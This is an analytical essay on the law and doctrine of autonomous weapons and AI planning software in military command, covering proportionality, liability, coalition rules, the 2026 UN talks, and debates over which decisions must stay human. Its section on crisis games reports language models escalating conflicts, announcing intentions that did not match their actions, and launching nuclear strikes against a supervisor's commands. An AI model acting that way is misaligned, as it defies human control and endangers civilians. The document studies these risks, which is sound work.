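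One solution is to separate permission to move from permission to attack. If the software sent drones to a place with a different civilian population, their permission to attack would be suspended until a person made a new estimate. This would take a few minutes with a working link, but without one the corps would lose the use of the drones there.

Nearly every target of an autonomous formation is an emerging one, and targets that appear suddenly cause the same difficulty for human crews. Quéguiner accepts that forces then need a faster analysis based on criteria set in advance, as long as it leaves room for practical precautions. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a Human Rights Watch report he cites, estimates of civilian harm usually worked fairly well for planned targets but not for emerging ones.

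### Advantage from the attack as a whole

Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, so the result depends on how much of the campaign counts as one attack. When they ratified the protocol, Britain and several other states declared that they would measure the advantage from an attack considered as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. The Rome Statute also refers to the "overall" advantage. The Pentagon's law of war manual goes further and allows commanders to consider the whole war strategy.

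Commanders have good reason to look beyond a single strike when judging proportionality. Quéguiner gives the example of an army that destroys every bridge over a river to stop an advance. Destroying one bridge achieves little by itself, so a pilot who considers only that bridge may find the attack disproportionate even when the operation as a whole is proportionate.

A large enough campaign can seem to justify anything, so the Red Cross commentary says that the advantage must be substantial and relatively close, and that commanders should disregard gains that would appear only in the long term. Suppose a program assigns 10,000 points to winning the war and calculates that a strike raises the chance of winning by half a percentage point. The strike will then score 50 points even if nobody can explain how it would help, and an advantage calculated this way is neither concrete nor direct.

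A single bad strike can also go unnoticed in campaign totals. In another invented example, software proposes destroying four bridges and a small fuel store. Stopping the enemy's advance is worth 40 points but requires destroying all four bridges, and each bridge strike is expected to kill two civilians. Destroying the fuel store is worth 1 point and is expected to kill eight. The whole package is worth 41 points, with 16 expected civilian deaths. The next table shows what happens when a planner removes one strike.

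| Strike removed | Points lost | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Any one bridge | 40 | 2 |
| The fuel store | 1 | 8 |

The bridges should be assessed as one attack because leaving one out defeats the purpose of striking the others. The fuel store contributes almost nothing, and including it in the same attack hides the harm from striking it. Software that scores campaigns should show the commander this comparison next to the total. The software can't determine whether eight deaths are excessive for stopping the advance, because the law provides no formula for weighing points against lives.

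A program that subtracts a penalty for each expected death from the campaign score has a similar fault. It allows a large enough gain to justify any amount of civilian harm, whereas the law prohibits some attacks outright. Software that draws one box around several separate military positions in a town and bombards the whole box would break another rule, Article 51(5)(a), however valuable the positions were in total.

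The people who carry out an attack must also use their own judgment, even when the attack is assessed as a whole. Quéguiner rejects some lawyers' argument that only those who give the orders can be criminally responsible for disproportionate harm in a coordinated attack. A tank driver who sees fleeing civilians take shelter under the targeted bridge must at least suspend fire and ask for confirmation. A drone that recognises only bridges and vehicles cannot make that check, so someone has to build it into the drone's operating limits or keep the drone away from such targets.

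### Command responsibility and a machine subordinate

Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Article 87 of the protocol requires commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their command, to report them, and to ensure that their subordinates know the law. Under Article 86, superiors may face punishment for not taking all feasible measures against a subordinate's breach if they knew of it or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen.

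Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to crimes by forces under a commander's "effective command and control". The prosecution must show that the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or refer them for prosecution. It must also show that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

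These rules presuppose a human subordinate who commits a crime. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, which courts do not attribute to software. If the drones in the town worked as designed, there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent. There is also nobody to punish, since retraining a model is maintenance rather than punishment. A court could try to treat the drones as "forces", but it would still have to find that they committed a crime, and the statute bars judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy.

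Command responsibility still applies when a person commits a crime with a machine. Suppose the duty officer had watched the film, understood that the attack would kill a clearly excessive number of people, and let it continue. If the commander knew that the officer had done this before and left the officer in charge, the commander could be liable for the officer's crime.

Distance may provide a further defence. In 2018, appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what a remote commander could do. A commander cut off from a formation by enemy jamming could argue similarly, which is another reason to examine the decisions made before the link failed.

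### Direct liability and state responsibility

Prosecutors can also charge the commander with committing the crime directly. Under the Rome Statute, it is a crime to intentionally launch a disproportionate attack, knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. At 20:00 the corps commander believed the town was empty, so this charge would probably fail.

Recklessness is easier to prove than intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly, but not through simple negligence. On that reading, a commander who knew that drones often mistook buses for armoured vehicles, and sent them into a crowded town anyway, could be guilty. The Rome Statute is usually stricter, requiring proof that the accused meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the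 ordinary course of events.

| Liability | Who is liable | What has to be shown | When it would apply in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime and the superior's failure to act | If the duty officer committed a crime that the commander should have prevented |
| Direct criminal liability | A person who planned, ordered or carried out the attack | Intent or knowledge, or recklessness under some rules | If the commander knew of a serious danger to civilians and accepted it |
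| State responsibility | The state | A breach of the law by its armed forces | If the staff carelessly missed the people entering the town |

A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 of the protocol makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may require it to pay compensation. According to Quéguiner, the state is responsible for negligence but not for a mistake made despite all feasible precautions. Victims struggle to bring a case because states usually have immunity in each other's courts and the International Court of Justice needs the consent of the states involved to hear one.

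### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in a 2007 essay, *Killer Robots*, that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its programmers and commander can't predict or control, so blaming them would be unfair. He also argues that punishing the machine makes no sense, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

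Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a human still chooses to use them. Sparrow objected that it is unfair to blame a commander for acts nobody could foresee. But the less predictable a weapon is, the more reckless it is to release it. A commander can be blamed for foreseeable harm if the weapon behaves predictably, and for using it at all if it is known to be erratic. The gap in responsibility remains mainly for a weapon that passed good tests and then failed in a way nobody had reason to expect.

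Others point out that human decisions also leave gaps in accountability. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It acknowledged breaches of the law of war but said they were not war crimes because the crew had not known the building was a hospital. The example shows that such gaps existed before autonomous weapons, but not that armed forces may widen them.

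The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious violations even if no individual had criminal intent. This would help victims more than a failed prosecution does, and it would give governments a financial reason to test their weapons. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for the deaths.

In 2019 the states that discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations endorsed the principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also cites in its discussion of defence. The principle rules out blaming the software but doesn't identify who should be held accountable. An armed force can establish this in advance by recording who set each limit, who supplied the facts behind it and who approved the full set of limits.

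The gap is wider for force allocation than for strikes. If the commander sends the brigade south on bad advice and the enemy overruns the north, trapping thousands of civilians, the commander has probably still committed no crime. A breach of the duty of constant care could make the state responsible, but the breach would be difficult to prove. In practice, the commander would answer to superiors and perhaps to a public inquiry.

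### Whether planning software needs a weapons review

Article 36 of the protocol requires each party to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The review determines whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Attack drones clearly need this review. Planning software is not a weapon, but it may be part of a method of warfare because it can change how an army uses its weapons.

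The ICRC wants reviews of decision-support software that is part of a weapon or of the process for using one. It also recommends, at least as good practice, that states consider reviewing any decision-support software used in decisions to use force or detain people. Software that ranks targets would need a review under the first standard, but neither standard would cover software that schedules fuel deliveries.

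A program that recommends where to send the brigade falls between the two. A legal review seems unnecessary if the program only compares march times, but it should probably have one if it also decides which sector gets the attack drones and which targets they are likely to meet there, because it then influences the use of weapons. The American policy on human judgment in the use of force does not cover such software, but a legal review is a different procedure and need not have the same scope.

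Reviewers can't examine every plan the software might produce, but they can check whether it treats civilian harm as a limit or only as one factor to weigh against others, and whether placing forces in towns ever raises a plan's score. The ICRC says they must also consider how people use the software, including automation bias. A recommendation can become a decision if officers don't check it carefully, so reviewers should test the software together with the officers who will use it.

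The ICRC calls for a new review whenever an armed force uses the software in a new way or changes it in a way that alters its function or effects. Raising the value of a bridge for one night would not normally meet that standard, but letting the program move drones without human approval, after months of only recommending moves, clearly would, even if the code had not changed.

### Coalitions with different rules

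Rules of engagement are orders on when military forces may use force. Governments base them on policy as well as law, so they can be stricter than the law, but they cannot permit what it prohibits. Allies may have ratified different treaties, and each country's forces in a coalition must follow that country's rules even when they fight under one commander.

Human crews handle these differences by refusing to strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Australian pilots under American direction reportedly aborted dozens of bombing runs because what they saw at the target did not match their briefings. With an autonomous system, nobody may have time to refuse, because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* warns, the system may act alongside allied systems, without communications and faster than a commander can intervene.

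Software that allocates targets across a coalition could make this worse. Suppose a corps has drones from country A, which requires human approval for each attack, and country B, which lets its drones attack any armoured vehicle in a set area. A tank stops near the hospital, and country A's drones do not bid for it because they lack approval. The auction then assigns the tank to country B's drones, even if they are less accurate. Over a night, the most doubtful targets would go to the country with the loosest rules, although nobody had decided that they should.

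The coalition could apply only the permissions that both countries share. That is simple and safe for allies, but the strictest member would then determine how everyone fights. Or the coalition could let each country's drones follow that country's rules and send any target that one country's rules exclude to a human. This keeps more of the force usable and makes the transfer of doubtful targets visible.

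If country A's scouts find targets for country B's drones, and country A knows that the attacks are unlawful, it may share responsibility for assisting those attacks. The software should therefore record which country supplied the information for each attack and which country's drone carried it out.

### The Red Cross position on decision support

The ICRC writes that careful use of decision-support software may help forces analyse information faster and more fully, choose weapons that cause less harm, and recognise civilians or protected emblems. It recommends that armed forces design some of these tools specifically to protect civilians. Such a tool could have raised the alarm in the town at 02:15.

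The ICRC's main condition for using software to plan attacks is that humans make the legal determinations. It calls someone who launches an attack solely on the software's output a "human rubber stamp". It says the software should let users challenge its output and show how current its data are, and developers should test it against enemy deception and realistic civilian behaviour. The ICRC also wants the software kept out of nuclear command and control, and wants no software to feed targets into weapons that attack people autonomously.

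It is less clear how these recommendations apply to the reserve brigade. The ICRC lists troop movements among the subjects on which such software advises, and wants human judgement preserved in all decisions that "pose risks to the life, liberty, and dignity of people" affected by war. Moving a brigade changes where the fighting happens, so that wording, read literally, covers it. But most of the detailed recommendations concern attacks and detention, and the document contains no guidance on what a human must determine before a march.

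The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't understand, predict and explain. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, in places where no civilians are present, with limits on the area, duration and number of attacks. The limits for the northern formation at the river meet much of this, since they exclude people on foot and set an area and a time. But they don't cap the total number of attacks, and there are civilians at the hospital.

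### The UN talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. According to a UN transcript, the treaty's expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The report went to a review conference in Geneva in November, which could have opened negotiations on binding rules. Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

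Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed such negotiations. When the conference ended on 21 November, the states had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and had not committed themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, but campaigners called the mandate watered down.

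JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to American and Russian opposition. ABC News reports the same accusation from activists, but says advocacy groups complained mostly about Russia. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement that all the others support. States that want a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, but the main military powers might then stay out.

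The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president spoke at the UN Security Council. Her statement, *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), demands in its title that no "weapon, technology or method of war" put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. That would cover planning software as well as drones, whereas the Geneva talks concern weapons. An accord limiting how long and how widely an autonomous weapon may attack would restrict what the corps commander can authorise at the river, but existing law would probably still govern the software that moves the brigade.

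## The dispute over which decisions must stay human

International law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, but it lets armed forces decide who chooses where a brigade goes. Military writers hold at least five views on which decisions must stay human. Nearly all of them want a person to set a campaign's aims. They disagree mostly about the decisions between those aims and individual strikes.

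### People command and machines control

In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) propose leaving command to humans and giving control to software. They want American forces to replace some large units with many small ones that can combine in different ways, such as a frigate and several uncrewed boats in place of three destroyers. Such a force would be hard for an enemy to predict, but also hard for a human staff to direct. They would therefore have the commander decide what the force should do and software work out which units do it.

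The commander enters the tasks and an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The software lists the forces it can reach by radio, and the commander picks the ones it may use. Those units then bid for tasks by reporting their position, condition and capabilities. The software simulates combinations of units and proposes one or more plans, which only the commander can approve or send back with different tasks.

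In the hypothetical corps, the commander could leave the reserve brigade off the list, and the software could not commit it, however well a plan using it scored. This is a valuable safeguard, but the list's reliance on radio contact is a problem. If jamming cut off the northern formation, it would drop off the list, and a plan built from the remaining units might treat the north as empty. Clark and colleagues would let an officer who can still reach those units take command of them, with software to help, but an uncrewed formation may have no such officer nearby.

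Three wargames set around 2035 tested the idea against a conventional force of about equal strength. The results supported many of the expected benefits. But the enemy followed a script, the organisers chose conflicts unlikely to grow into large wars, and the players mostly accepted the software's proposals without much analysis. The games are therefore weak evidence that people would really be in command.

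### A commander with a smaller staff

Benjamin Jensen, an Army reserve officer who studies strategy at CSIS, wants AI agents to take over much of the staff's work. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, he argues that headquarters still have the structure Napoleon gave them but have grown so large that missiles and drones can easily find them. Agents would read reports, draft plans, play the enemy and vary the assumptions. A small team of officers would spend the time saved on "what if" questions, and the commander would choose from several options and refine the choice.

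Jensen's team compared designs for such a staff in three scenarios: a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, missile strikes on the island and a landing there. In the design that did best in all three, agents continuously revised the plan using feedback from people, doctrine and new data. However, the article gives no scores and doesn't explain how the team judged the designs.

A smaller staff has fewer people to notice what the agents miss. The agents may have replaced the officer who would have rung the northern formation's neighbours to ask what they could hear. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises a related worry, that commanders who all rely on AI would centralise command inside an imperfect model.

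### Situations without precedent

Hunter and Bowen think both proposals rest on a false view of war. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), they argue that machine learning works by induction, which means generalising from past examples, while command requires abduction, which means finding the best explanation for facts that may fit no known pattern. They hold that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction, and they apply this to tactics as well as strategy.

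When the north goes silent, an inductive program might find that most jammed formations in its records later reappeared. An officer might instead notice that the jamming began ten minutes before the southern gap opened, and suspect that the enemy opened the gap to draw the brigade away from the river. The officer could suspect this even if the records contained no example of such a trick.

Johnson reaches a similar conclusion from the work of John Boyd, the American air force officer who described combat decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), Johnson argues that orientation matters most, because experience and culture give an observation its meaning. Many readers instead take Boyd's cycle as a case for speed, but a program without that background can react very quickly to something it has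 misread. Johnson also doubts that confining AI to tactical tasks would contain its effects, since small actions can have strategic consequences.

This argument was stronger against the systems of 2022 than it is now. A current language model, given the times of the jamming and the breakthrough and asked why both happened, will probably include a trap among its explanations. An older counterexample is the program AlphaGo, which played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that human masters first took for a mistake and that proved pivotal. This counts against the idea that programs can only repeat what people have done, though it doesn't show that a program can run a campaign, because Go has fixed rules and an agreed winner.

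A narrower version of the objection still holds. Nobody can measure in advance how often a program will be right about situations that have never occurred. The same is true of generals, and Ludendorff's record in 1918 gives little reason to trust their judgment in such situations. But a high score on last year's exercises is still weak evidence of how a program will perform when the enemy tries something new. Wilcox and Metcalf make this point when they call machine learning fragile, because its performance depends on how well the training data cover the situation.

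### Cheaper prediction, more valuable judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) applies economics to military AI. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, the paper divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Judgment means working out which action best fits one's goals and values. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes the data and judgment that go with it more valuable, much as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink. An army with more AI would therefore need better data and clearer judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect wars with AI to bring plenty of uncertainty, organisational friction and controversy.

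Suppose the corps's software could predict perfectly that the river line will fall without the brigade and that the southern gap will close without it. The commander could no longer justify the choice by the odds and would have to decide whether the river or the gap matters more, which no forecast can determine.

Johnson objects that the line between prediction and judgment will blur, as it seems to in the corps's software. A predicted 72.5 percent chance of "holding" a sector depends on somebody's decision about whether a sector still counts as held if the enemy has taken one village. Goldfarb and Lindsay also show only that judgment becomes more valuable, and an army can still leave that judgment to whoever sets the software's task values.

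### Strategies that officers cannot follow

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect that commanders will come to carry out strategies devised by AI. They argue that advanced AI will produce its best plans by reasoning in ways that people don't, so the most creative plans will be the hardest to understand. They compare this to the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, when Grant left his supply lines and marched his army between two enemy forces. Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried out his part, and the city fell. Future commanders would have to accept a plan that looks equally reckless, or reject it and risk losing to an enemy that follows its own AI's plans.

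Hill and Blair don't think explanations solve this. A program can give a comforting explanation of its plan that has little to do with how it produced the plan, and officers in battle have no time to check. Hill and Blair also cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis, in which leaders took longer to decide because they questioned the system's logic.

Their remedy comes from the artillery, where gunners fire only when two independent calculations match. Several separately developed AIs would study the same problem, and a plan would reach the commander only if they agreed. If they disagreed, a human would look for biased data or a faulty model.

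The agreement test would probably filter out the plans Hill and Blair want. If each of four systems has a 30 percent chance of finding a brilliant but strange plan, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one finds it and a less than 1 percent chance that all four do. The comparison with gunnery is also weak, because a gunner can correct the aim after seeing where the first shell lands, while a corps commander can send the brigade only once before tomorrow. Sherman, moreover, knew Grant and had reason to trust him.

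The disagreement test is more promising. If three systems recommend the south and one recommends the north, the commander should find out the fourth system's assumptions about the silent formation.

### Capability or authority

Some of these objections concern what machines can do, and better models may remove them. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites measurements by METR, which tests AI models. In 2023 the best models had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert four minutes. By August 2026 that task length had passed 16 hours. Progress was uneven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

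An argument that depends on the technology's current weaknesses can therefore become outdated before an army finishes writing its doctrine. Wilcox and Metcalf, who watched officers struggle with an older model at the Army War College, concede that the technology has already advanced. They add that the "cognitive and moral dilemmas persist", a claim that doesn't depend on which model is used.

Nichols, a hobbyist who runs dozens of AI agents, wants the Pentagon to treat such agents as subordinates under a commander's intent, but accepts that ordering an agent into a position doesn't make it answerable, so commanders must own every authority and risk. This matters because, according to The Forge, an Australian defence website, officers have to justify their decisions in war to their superiors, politicians and the public, which is hard to do for a recommendation that nobody can explain.

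Imagining a program that outperforms every general in every test helps separate the two kinds of objection. Few people would object to letting such a program decide which drone watches which road, but many would still object to letting it decide to risk losing the north. Tests can show how likely the river line is to hold, but not who has the right to decide how much loss the country should accept there.

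Commanders would keep the authority to overrule more capable software, but they would need stronger grounds for doing so. Today, an officer who overrules the software on a hunch needs little excuse. If the software had a long record of better results, an officer who overruled it and lost a battalion would have to justify the decision.

### When waiting for approval loses

The prediction that the side waiting for human approval will lose is the most urgent argument for wider delegation. Whether it holds depends on how long the approval takes compared with the action. Suppose two sides each need $a$ minutes to carry out a move, and one of them also waits $d$ minutes for a person to approve it. Compared with the other side, the waiting side makes only this share of the moves:

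$$\frac{a}{a+d}.$$

Waiting can still be worthwhile if the approving officer catches mistakes. If the officer corrects every faulty recommendation, the waiting side makes more sound moves than it would without approval whenever the share of faulty recommendations is above

$$\frac{d}{a+d}.$$

The times in the table are invented.

| Move | Time to carry out | Time to approve | Moves compared with a side that doesn't wait | Approval pays if more than this share is faulty |
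|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone attacks a vehicle | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 67% | 33% |
| An aircraft in the air changes targets | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 83% | 17% |
| The reserve brigade moves south | 180 minutes | 10 minutes | 95% | 5% |

If the officer catches only half the faults, the threshold for the brigade rises to 10 percent. The calculation also weights all mistakes equally, which understates the case for checking the brigade's move, since one wrong march can lose a sector. The table excludes missile defence because a late interception is useless.

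The speed argument is therefore strong for drone attacks and missile defence but weak for the movement of large ground forces. Clark and colleagues accept some delay even in a design meant to speed up decisions. They warn that units may move, lose contact or be destroyed while a commander reviews a plan, but expect the review to take much less time than traditional planning.

A lost link is a different problem from a slow one because approval never arrives. ARI, an American advocacy group, accepts that this is the strongest case for autonomy, but adds that a lost link also cuts off the person who could stop a mistake, so the arguments for and against full autonomy draw on the same facts. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough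 to recognise a bus in a picture, but it would be useless as a standard for the brigade, for which an army could easily require ten minutes.

### Allocation that changes the aims

The first four views assume that people can set the aims and leave at least some of the allocation to machines. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Suppose the corps commander enters two tasks, to hold the river and to exploit the gap, and the software finds that one brigade can't do both. It offers a plan with a 70 percent chance of success in the south if the northern task changes from holding the river to delaying the enemy for six hours.

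This appears on the screen as an allocation of forces, but it abandons the river, and a government may have promised the people living behind it that the army would stay. Clark and colleagues foresee plans that the available forces can't carry out, and would have the commander change the tasks and run the software again. This takes longer, but it requires a person to enter the less ambitious goal. If the software offered a menu of finished plans instead, the commander could approve the same change as a detail of one option without noticing it.

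Armed forces could let software move units between tasks but require it to refer every change to a task's wording or standard to the commander who set it. Applied strictly, this rule would overwhelm the commander with trivial requests, because formations constantly fall slightly short of their tasks. The commander would need to give each task some slack, such as letting the river line bend by one kilometre but not two. Aims and allocation would then stay separate only as far as someone had thought through that slack in advance.

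### Machines that answer each other

Escalation is the clearest example of how tactical software can change the aims of a war. Johnson notes that tightly coupled systems, in which one event quickly triggers the next, leave little time to recover from a failure. Two opposing forces that respond to each other automatically would form such a system, even though nobody would have designed it as a whole.

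Suppose one side's software answers every ten attacks with nine, and the other side's answers every ten with thirteen. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are these ratios, the fighting grows whenever

$$r_1 r_2 > 1.$$

Here the product is $0.9 \times 1.3 = 1.17$, so each full exchange is 17 percent larger than the one before. After ten exchanges, which might take half an hour, an exchange is nearly five times as large as at the start. The first side's commander approved a rule under which its forces always respond with less than they received, but the fight still escalates because the outcome also depends on the enemy's multiplier, which only the enemy knows.

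### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the design, in which each game began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack, and the models chose each turn from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. All five models escalated, with no predictable pattern, but peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones and nuclear use was rare.

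Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have shown similar behaviour. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment with 12 models. Stronger reasoning did not remove the danger, and models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Both players moved at the same time. Each announced an intention and then chose one of about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the stated intention. The game sometimes randomly replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

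Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose accommodation or withdrawal. Every game ended with a winner, which may have made concessions less attractive than they are in real crises.

Deadlines changed the results sharply. Excluding games between copies of the same model, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. These are small numbers, but they suggest that the corps should also test the software with deadlines, because telling it that the brigade must arrive before dawn may change its advice in a way that tests without a deadline would miss.

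*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. It is a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, led by the same Jensen who wants smaller staffs. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers across 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

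All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

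The benchmark has no correct answers and no human comparison group, so it can't show whether 23 percent is high. In a US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, which included human experts but left out nuclear weapons, models could be more aggressive than the experts. The inconsistency matters more for planning software. A staff that asks once and gets a firm recommendation doesn't know whether a second run would give a different one, though it could check in a minute by asking five times.

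It is also unclear whether the escalation comes from the text on which companies trained the models, the instructions or the game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two AI-led nuclear powers with a border dispute and concluded that nobody knows the cause. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that games with language models should not inform plans or doctrine without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check. One reason is that a model often acts as both umpire and player, so its wording as umpire can itself escalate the crisis. For now, Matlin would use such games only to find faults in the models.

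None of these studies tested software that allocates a corps's forces, so they can't show that such software would escalate, but they do give reasons not to let it make those allocations. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions. These statements don't cover cross-border strikes by conventional forces.

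### Who would decide what

The next table applies the five views to nine functions of command. Several entries extend a view to a function that its holders don't discuss.

| Function | People command, machines control | Smaller staff | Command can't be automated | Prediction and judgment | Speed and machine-made strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human, with machine advice |
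| Weighting the main effort | Human, through the tasks | Human, from the agents' options | Human | Human | Machine; a human steps in if AIs disagree |
| Accepting risk | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human, perhaps without understanding the plan |
| Designing plans | Machine; human approves | Agents draft, human refines | Human; machine calculates | Human, using machine predictions | Machine |
| Assigning platforms | Machine, from units the commander releases | Agents propose, human approves | Human, with machine help | Machine, where data are good and goals clear | Machine |
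| Releasing reserves | Human makes them available, machine assigns them | Human, from the agents' options | Human | Human | Machine in fast fights; otherwise human |
| Authorising force | Human approves the plan | Human | Human | Human | Machine, within limits, where seconds count |
| Escalating | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human, if there is time |
| Ending operations | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |

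The row on reserves is too broad to use in practice, because a few spare drones and a brigade need different arrangements. A human decision to stop still has to reach the forces, so the last row is less settled than it looks. Under the limits set for the river, the northern formation may attack until 06:00. If the government agrees to a ceasefire at 04:00 while the link is down, and no other signal gets through, the attacks could continue for two hours, and the enemy might reasonably conclude that the ceasefire was a trick.
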